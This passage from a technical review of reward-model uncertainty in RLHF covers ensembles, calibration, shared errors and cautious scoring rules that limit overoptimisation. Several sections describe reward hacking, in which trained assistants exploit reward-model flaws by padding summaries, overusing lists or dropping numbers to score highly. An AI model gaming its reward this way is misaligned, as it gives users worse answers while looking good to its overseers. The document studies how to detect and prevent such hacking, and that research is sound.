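The last option is the most expensive, because each member needs its own language model trained from scratch.

Suppose five members score two drafts of a memo:

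| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Draft B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The average scores differ by 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses a range of two standard deviations either side of each average. This gives draft A a range of 1.4 to 2.6 and draft B a range of −0.4 to 2.4. The ranges overlap, so the preference for A counts as unconfident. Comparing the top of each range with the bottom of the other puts the probability that a person prefers A between 27% and 95%.

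This range is wide partly because it doesn't account for how each member's two scores are related. In the table, members that score A highly tend to score B highly too, and all five score A above B. The gap between the two scores averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.44, which gives a range of 53% to 87%.

Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so all of a member's scores can also shift by an arbitrary amount. Adding 10 to both of member 1's scores would raise the standard deviation for draft A from 0.29 to about 4.5. To prevent such shifts, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same correction and notes that developers often overlook it.

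### Calibration is an average

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's predictions into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with how often its predictions were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer in 1,000 comparisons:

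| Average confidence | Comparisons | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 216 | 54% | 1 point |
| 70% | 300 | 192 | 64% | 6 points |
| 90% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 12 points |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5.8$ percentage points, or 0.058. The model is overconfident, mostly when it is nearly certain.

A low ECE does not mean the confidence is useful. If this model attached its overall accuracy, 64.2%, to every prediction, its ECE would be zero, but as with the assistant that always answers "70% board", nobody could use the confidence to decide which memos to check. Errors can also cancel within a group. If a model is right about 99% of short replies and 81% of long ones, and attaches 90% confidence to both, it looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two. An assistant that learns to write long replies would then mostly produce answers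 on which the reward model is overconfident.

A reward model's low confidence in a preference is different from doubt about whether its score is right. A model may predict a 60% chance that people prefer one response because people really are split 60–40, or because its training data included nothing similar and the prediction could be badly wrong. Ensembles interest researchers because they might distinguish these cases, since their members should agree on 60% in the first and give scattered predictions in the second.

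### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models shows when they are wrong. They trained an ensemble on human judgments of which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Each model started from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the judgments.

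The average prediction was well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the ensemble had not trained on. But the disagreement between members was of little use for choosing which comparisons to train on next. Gleave and Irving estimate that one person working full time would need over four years to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each, so it would help to collect only those that fill gaps in what the ensemble has learned. They tested several ways of choosing 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, including picking those on which members disagreed most. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

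This could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on choices drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate the error in each prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

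Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model. Disagreement had worked better in earlier research by Christiano and colleagues, where it reduced the data needed in about three-quarters of simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. The summary experiments covered only one task and drew comparisons from a fixed pool, which may understate what a method could gain by creating its own. Gleave and Irving also note that the correlation was still rising with ensemble size, so thousands of members might be enough. Whether that would help depends on how much of their error the members share.

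### When every member makes the same mistake

Write each member's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$. If these parts are independent and average zero, the average of $J$ members has an error with variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

The disagreement between members depends only on $\text{Var}(u)$, because the shared part moves every score by the same amount. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5:

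| Members | Visible spread | Real error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 5 | about 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 20 | about 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 100 | about 0.5 | 1.00 |

Someone who treated the spread among five reward models as a full measure of their error would expect the true score to lie within 1 point of the average about 95% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true score falls in that range only 67% of the time. Adding models barely helps, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

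If the shared error instead had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the individual errors had a standard deviation of 1, five members would show a spread of about 1, twice as large as before, but their average would have an error of only 0.49. So the ensemble with more disagreement would be more accurate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a system uses such an average to choose the best of $K$ answers. An error that raises every answer to a prompt equally does no harm here, since it does not change which answer wins. The danger comes from shared errors that favour some answers over others. If the ensemble's error has variance $v$ and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by an average of at most

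$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

once any error common to all the answers is set aside. With the five members above, $v = 1.05$, so the bound is 1.2 points for two answers and 2.7 for 32. Without the shared error it would be 0.6 for 32 answers. The chosen answer can fall short of the best one available by at most twice the bound on average. These are worst-case limits, and in simulations the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound. A version for searches that adapt as they go requires the limit on errors to hold given everything the search has already seen, which training against a reward model can violate.

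They also prove that nobody can measure this shared error from the scores alone. Suppose every member scores long replies 2 points higher than short ones. The scores and the disagreement are the same whether long replies really are 2 points better or every member overrates them by 2 points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgment or a test with a known answer.

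An outside judge makes mistakes too, and comparing every reward model in an ensemble with the same imperfect judge makes the judge's errors look like errors the models share. In a simulation where the variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, measuring it against one noisy judge gave estimates of up to 1.63. Using two judges with unrelated errors kept the estimate at about 0.62, but such judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So outside evidence was least reliable for tasks like writing a memo, which have no answer key.

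They also give a guaranteed upper limit on the ensemble's error, calculated from a sample of answers scored by two such judges. On real maths problems the limit was correct but too loose to be useful. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. It would take about 100,000 pairs to make the limit informative.

### How many independent opinions?

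If the average correlation between members' errors is $\rho$, and all are equally accurate, $J$ members are worth as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example with five members, $\rho = 0.8$ and the ensemble is worth 1.2 independent members. No number of members could raise this above 1.25.

Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four real reward models from three model families and found that it was worth about 1.5 independent votes. They also cite Guneet Kohli's finding that nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth about two. Both estimates rely on imperfect standards to identify errors, but they suggest that using models from different developers does not guarantee different mistakes.

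Averaging the reward models' scores still helped somewhat. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, and every combination of five reward models was used to choose among them. Averaging all five raised the share of problems with a correct answer chosen by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one, and made the chosen answers' scores less inflated. But the average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one. Other ways of combining the scores, including penalising disagreement, did not reliably do better than averaging.

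Reward models in an ensemble are more diverse when they start from different language models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both the summary and helpfulness tasks.

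When they used the largest reward models to choose among summaries, a stronger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one at these rates:

| Reward model | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five members with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The improvement supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, but the more diverse reward models still shared some mistakes. After training against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries also doubled in length. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can represent uncertainty well where the evidence is closely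 balanced but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Comparing current methods

*RewardUQ* gives a broader and more recent comparison, with larger language models and more kinds of uncertainty estimate:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on one fixed language model |
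| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of extra weights, each adjusting all layers of the language model |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns that switch off parts of the final layer's input |
| Laplace approximation | A bell curve over the weights of a single linear head |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely training has made that answer.

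The researchers started from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also used Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They tested on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

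Besides accuracy and ECE, they counted how often the models were confidently right and confidently wrong, where "confident" means that the ranges for the two answers do not overlap. Suppose an ensemble ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 400 of them confidently, and gets 200 wrong, 40 of them confidently. Then 9% of its confident predictions are wrong, compared with 29% of the others, so its confidence is a useful guide to which ones to check. *RewardUQ* combines these counts into a ranking score:

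$$\frac{\text{confidently right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confidently wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}$$

Here the score is $400/840 - 40/360 \approx 0.37$. But the score also rises with accuracy. If the same 440 confident predictions were spread at random over the right and wrong ones, they would give no warning of errors, yet the score would still be about 0.17. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that a method is better at identifying its own errors.

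The Laplace approximation scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Skywork models led to more correct predictions and more confident correct ones, especially for the two methods that leave the language model unchanged. With general-purpose Qwen3 models, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model to the task. This suggests that many earlier studies, which mostly started from general-purpose models, could have obtained better results without changing how they measured uncertainty.

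The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to larger models being more overconfident. Small models mostly gave probabilities close to 50%, but the paper's calibration diagrams show that they were also slightly overconfident in the few cases where they gave high confidence.

Calibration was reasonable overall, with an ECE usually below 0.10. The researchers had chosen training settings that kept the ECE on UltraFeedback to at most 0.05, so some of this calibration carried over to the new test. They also measured how far people's actual preference rates fell outside the predicted ranges. For example, if the lower ends of the ranges for a group of pairs averaged 60% but people preferred the first answer only 55% of the time, the error would be 0.05. This error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter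 Qwen3 model. Wide ranges make a small error easy to achieve, since a range from 0% to 100% would never miss.

These results are more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, but they answer a different question. *RewardUQ* did not compare disagreement with the error in each predicted probability or test the methods on answers from an assistant trained to score highly. It gives developers good reason to choose a better starting model, but it doesn't show that disagreement will reveal the errors that training an assistant to score highly would exploit.

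### Uncertainty from a single model

The Laplace approximation needs only one reward model. A language model describes each answer as a list of numbers $z$, and the head gives each number a weight. The uncertainty in an answer's score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ describe the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The score is more certain along features that often differed between the two answers.

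Suppose length and humour are two features that vary independently, and $\lambda = 0.01$. If the answers differed by one unit of length in 10,000 comparisons, a unit of length adds an uncertainty of 0.01. If they differed by one unit of humour in only four comparisons, a unit of humour adds 0.5. A unit of a feature that never differed would add 10. The method is therefore good at identifying features that rarely differed in the comparisons.

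However, this version of $H$ depends only on which answers people compared, not on which they preferred. If hurried annotators chose the longer answer in all 10,000 comparisons because it looked thorough, the uncertainty about length would still be 0.01. The method would not detect their mistake, and an ensemble trained on the same comparisons probably wouldn't either.

*RewardUQ* describes, but does not test, other reward models that predict both an average reward and a variance for each answer. The variance represents how much the reward itself varies, for instance because people want different things. A larger variance moves the predicted preference towards 50%. The variance could help an assistant recognise a question on which users differ, but it does not measure how little the model has learned about an unfamiliar answer.

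In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to predict several points on the range of possible rewards, then adjust the width of the range using examples with known rewards. With a target of 90%, the adjusted range contains the true reward at least 90% of the time on average. Like the guarantee for the robot choosing between two bowls, this one holds only if new answers are of the same kind as the examples. Pan and colleagues designed the method for training an assistant, but training changes the answers the assistant writes, so they may stop resembling the examples.

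### Answers unlike the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested this kind of change on a single reward model trained to judge English summaries. They translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
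| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar summaries did much more harm than unfamiliar posts. This is a concern because training mainly changes an assistant's answers, not users' requests.

They then replaced, inserted or deleted random words to make the summaries increasingly strange. At first, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With very garbled summaries, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary English. Its confidence was therefore most misleading on somewhat unusual summaries, which are harder for people to notice than nonsense. However, random word changes are artificial, and it is unclear whether people's original preferences still apply to heavily garbled text.

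Errors on unfamiliar answers can also be biased in one direction. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied a model that scores the individual steps of solutions to visual maths problems. The model tended to overestimate the value of steps, especially on problems unlike its training data. If every model in an ensemble overestimated in this way, their disagreement would not reveal the error.

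LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar answers directly, with a measure calculated from the two rewards in a comparison:

$$S = -\ln\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)$$

A higher $S$ suggests that the pair is less like the training data. When one pair had translated summaries and the other had English ones, $S$ was higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But $S$ falls as the rewards rise. It is −1.7 for two answers that each score 1, and −5.7 for two that each score 5. An answer that earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model would therefore make the pair seem more like the training data, so this check could fail on the answers that training against the reward model tends to produce.

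## Does caution about an uncertain reward improve results?

A system with uncertain reward estimates still has to choose when it has nobody to ask. If it maximises the average reward, it ignores that uncertainty, as the memo example showed. A cautious system instead lowers the scores of options whose reward is uncertain. In experiments, this has often prevented bad outcomes, but average quality has been little better than with simple averaging. The benefit of caution also depends on the system being uncertain about the right things.

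### Reading a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied caution to reward functions that designers write by hand. A designer usually checks such a function against the situations she has in mind, and in other situations its scores may be arbitrary. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what she wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she writes, $w^*$ the weights she really has, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the robot's routes when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training world, such as the number of steps on grass. The robot assumes that

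$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

This is the noisily rational model again, except that the human chooses between reward functions instead of actions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over $w^*$.

The test world, Lavaland, is a grid where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer never thinks of lava, which covers 5% of the test map. Since the training map has no lava, the robot would behave the same way there whatever weight the reward gave lava. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot's belief about it stays at the prior.

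Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or 20, and a shortcut across one lava cell saves four steps worth 1 each:

| Route | Lava is worth −20 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −16 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Around it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that treats the missing weight as zero crosses the lava, and so does one that maximises the average reward. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* samples reward functions from its posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around. If the prior were more pessimistic, with a worst possibility of −100 instead of −20, crossing would average about −23, and a robot that maximises the average would go around without this extra caution. Planning for the worst case therefore matters most when the prior underestimates how bad surprises can be.

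Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one reward function scores routes X and Y at 3 and 5, and another scores them at 9 and 5. The worst scores are 3 for X and 5 for Y, so the robot takes Y. Subtracting 6 from both of the second function's scores doesn't change which route scores higher under that function, but the worst scores become 3 and −1, so the robot takes X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by giving the average features from the training world a score of zero. They suspect this worked because the test maps were similar to the training map. The robot was also more reliable when it considered the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route.

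In the experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also avoided cells that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that penalised lava fitted the training world equally well. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

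These experiments used small simulated worlds with simple reward functions and no human designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the table above, it gives up 24 if lava turns out to be valuable. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. A robot that asked what lava was worth before choosing a route would average 9.3, compared with 4 for always crossing and 0 for always going around.

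### Combining several reward models

Developers face a similar choice when the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores into one. They took the average, the minimum, or the average minus $k$ times the variance. Here are three answers scored by three members, with $k = 0.5$:

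| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Variance | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.00 | 4.9 | 0.007 | 5.00 |
| B | 8, 2, 6 | 5.33 | 2.0 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| C | 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 | 9.00 | 8.9 | 0.007 | 9.00 |

B has the higher average, but A scores higher under both cautious rules. With the variance penalty, A scores higher for any $k$ above about 0.054. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance, which gives 4.92 for A and 2.84 for B. Their rule is easier to set up because doubling every score doesn't change the ranking. With the variance penalty, a developer would have to halve $k$, because the variance would quadruple.

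If each member were equally likely to be right, B would be worth 0.33 more on average, so these scores do not prove that A is better. Caution can help because a system often picks the highest-scoring of many answers, and an answer may score highest by mistake. Suppose there are 50 familiar answers worth 5 each, scored with a typical error of 0.1, and 50 unusual answers worth 3 each, scored with a typical error of 2. The top familiar score will be about 5.2 and the top unusual score about 7.5, so a system that trusts the scores picks an answer worth 3. Subtracting the error variance lowers the top unusual score to about 3.5, so the system picks a familiar answer worth 5 instead.

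This penalty is a rough substitute for Bayesian inference. A correct posterior would not need it, because it would already have pulled the unreliable scores towards the typical quality of unusual answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that picking the top-scoring of $N$ answers leads to reward hacking when $N$ is large, meaning that errors in the reward affect the choice more than quality does. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows.

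None of these rules helps when all the members make the same mistake. If answer C is a padded reply that is really worth 3, it still wins under every rule in the table.

### Two early experiments

Coste and colleagues tested whether caution prevents overoptimisation, which means raising a learned reward so far that true quality falls. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these comparisons. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they reversed 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators.

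They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and used each rule to pick the best. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean judgments and 75% with noisy ones. Quality did not fall as the number of answers grew when the rule was the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the average when the judgments were noisy.

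Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Developers usually limit it with a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the assistant to move away from the starting model. The penalty reduces an answer's reward by

$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the assistant's probability of writing answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's. Without this penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ was enough to prevent it. With noisy judgments, a single reward model needed $\lambda = 0.2$, which noticeably lowered quality.

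Changes in disagreement during training help explain the difference. With noisy judgments, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when training used the average score, but only by about 20% when it used the variance penalty. So averaging let the assistant move towards answers whose scores were doubtful. However, the noise came from reversing judgments at random, which favours ensembles because random reversals don't create the biases that real annotators may share.

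Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found less benefit from caution. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one. The ensembles have five members from different pretraining runs, and each rule picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies:

| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Assistant replies, largest |
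|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Compared with simple averaging, caution helped slightly with the smallest reward models and lowered the win rate with the largest. The minimum probably did poorly partly because it uses only one of the five scores. If the errors in these scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, the minimum has more than twice the variance of the average.

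*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) concluded instead that the minimum was the better choice. Its ensemble had separate linear heads on one shared language model, so the best rule may depend on how the members differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained assistants by reinforcement learning. These are the larger reward model's scores for assistants trained on the smallest reward models, where higher is better:

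| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Single model | Average of five | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With a single reward model, loosening the KL penalty made the assistant much worse. The ensembles allowed more training before quality fell, but quality still fell at the loosest setting. The cautious rule did worse than the average at all three settings.

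The larger reward model was trained on the same human data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more overoptimisation. Besides the overused lists and longer summaries, they found that training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. This happened with every member of the ensemble.

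### Changing less where the score is uncertain

Instead of lowering uncertain scores, a developer can make it more costly for the assistant to change its behaviour on answers with uncertain scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this by multiplying the KL penalty by the score's variance:

$$r(y) - \sigma^2(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

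In the earlier example, the penalty for making an answer twice as likely would be about 0.005 for A and 4.3 for B. The assistant can therefore learn from A's score with almost no penalty, but it needs strong evidence before it writes answers like B more often.

A simulated choice between three responses, where the worst response has the least reliable score, illustrates the benefit. Training started from choosing at random, and ordinary training ended up worse than that in 39% of cases. Taking the variance of the scores into account reduced this to 0.15%. There is also a proof that a simplified version of the method is never more likely than ordinary training to do worse than the starting model. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, average zero and have known variances. A shared bias toward long answers would violate the first two assumptions.

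Banerjee and colleagues then trained 80 assistants with each method in seven combinations of language model and reward source. Here are three of the combinations:

| Language model and reward source | Chance of doing worse than the start, ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |

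The method significantly reduced the risk of bad results in all seven combinations, but average quality did not differ significantly in any of them.

The GPT-2 test is the strongest evidence, because a separate, larger reward model judged the results. In the other six combinations, a language model gave a range of scores for each answer, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The cautious method therefore had correct uncertainty estimates, which a real developer would not have. The method also helped less when uncertainty varied less between answers. For one pair of models, ordinary training produced results with 4.5 times the variance of the cautious method's when scores could range from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times when they could range from 1 to 10.

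### Should uncertainty raise or lower a reward?

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use a single formula to derive the rules for combining scores. They start from ordinary training with a KL penalty, where the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. They then ask what single number should replace $r$ when the reward is uncertain.

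If the developer maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty, the result depends on the mean reward $\mu$ but not on the variance. To adjust the reward up or down for its variance, the developer has to add an assumption.

One option is to treat $e^{r/\lambda}$ as proportional to the probability that an answer counts as a success, and to average this probability over the possible rewards. Matching the result to $e^{\tilde r/\lambda}$ gives

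$$\tilde r_{+} = \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]$$

The other option is to imagine an adversary who can replace the belief $p$ about the reward with a less favourable belief $q$, but who pays $\lambda$ times the divergence of $q$ from $p$. The developer then uses the lowest value the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r_{-} = \min_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \lambda D(q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

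For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, completing the square in the exponent gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tr}\big] = e^{\mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2}$$

Setting $t = 1/\lambda$ in the success formula and $t = -1/\lambda$ in the adversary formula yields

$$\tilde r_{+} = \lambda\Big(\frac{\mu}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}\Big) = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \tilde r_{-} = -\lambda\Big(-\frac{\mu}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}\Big) = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

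The plus sign therefore comes from averaging the chance of success, and the minus sign from guarding against an adversary. The adversary's best move is to shift the bell curve down by $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The penalty for this move is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, which offsets half the shift and leaves a net reduction of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$.

With $\lambda = 1$, answer B would be worth 8.44 under the plus sign and 2.22 under the minus sign. The plus sign raises the value of uncertain answers, which would encourage an assistant to exploit errors in the reward model. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the minus sign to prevent reward hacking.

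The minus formula also explains how the three rules are related. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the average, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is the special case for a bell curve, with $k = 1/(2\lambda)$. For answer B's three scores, which do not form a bell curve, the results are:

| $\lambda$ | Exact formula | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.01 | 5.02 |
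| 1 | 3.08 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | −25.8 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the bell-curve formula gives a value far below B's lowest score of 2, which no belief based on those three scores could justify.

Hahami and colleagues offer $k = 1/(2\lambda)$ as a default that developers would not need to tune, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test it. The default seems too strong in practice. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $k$ would be 50, whereas they used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues accept that the right amount of caution need not match the KL penalty, and that a tuned $k$ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty. Five ensemble members also estimate the variance only roughly, with a typical error of about 71%, and a large $k$ would magnify that error. The derivation is therefore more useful for explaining the form of the penalty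 than for setting its size.

### Giving doubtful scores less weight

Uncertainty can also affect how much an assistant learns from each score. In a common training method, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful reply scores 8, a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, and the average of all four replies is 9. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the training signal is +1.66 for the wordy reply and −0.15 for the helpful one, so training makes the wordy reply more likely and the helpful one less likely.

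Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they convert its width into an error variance $n_i$ for each reply. They estimate the real variation between replies, $s^2$, by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the scores. The training signal is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The scores in the example have a variance of about 44. If the error variance is 100 for the wordy reply and 1 for each of the others, then $s^2$ is about 18. The wordy reply's signal falls from 1.66 to 0.40, which removes most of the harm. But the helpful reply's signal gets slightly worse, at −0.22, because the method still compares each score with the unweighted average of 9. If the wordy reply's score also counted for less in the average, the average would fall to about 6.1 and the helpful reply would get a positive signal.

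One very uncertain reply can also stop the assistant from learning from any reply in the group. If the wordy reply's error variance were above about 173, the estimate of $s^2$ and all four training signals would fall to almost zero.

Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model identified which of its predictions were reliable. On the half of the UltraFeedback test set that each method was most certain about, their method had a mean squared error of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary ensemble. They also say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for the reward model's predictions, not for assistants trained with it.

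### What caution gives up

A cautious rule lowers quality when it rejects an uncertain answer that the reward model was right to score highly. Suppose an unusual draft scores 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and an ordinary draft scores 5.5 with almost no uncertainty. Subtracting $k = 0.5$ times the variance lowers the unusual draft's score to 5, so the rule picks the ordinary one. If the average scores are accurate, that choice is 1.5 points worse. The loss may be acceptable if a bad draft could do serious damage, but not if someone will read the draft and can easily reject it.

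The same penalty favours familiar answers over new ones, whether the new ones are good or bad. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deliberately penalises unfamiliar answers. It identifies them by their large prediction error, a signal that researchers reward when they want machines to explore. The penalty reduced reward hacking when a system picked the best of many answers. However, unfamiliarity alone cannot distinguish an original solution from a trick that exploits the reward model, just as the robot in Lavaland could not tell lava from gold.

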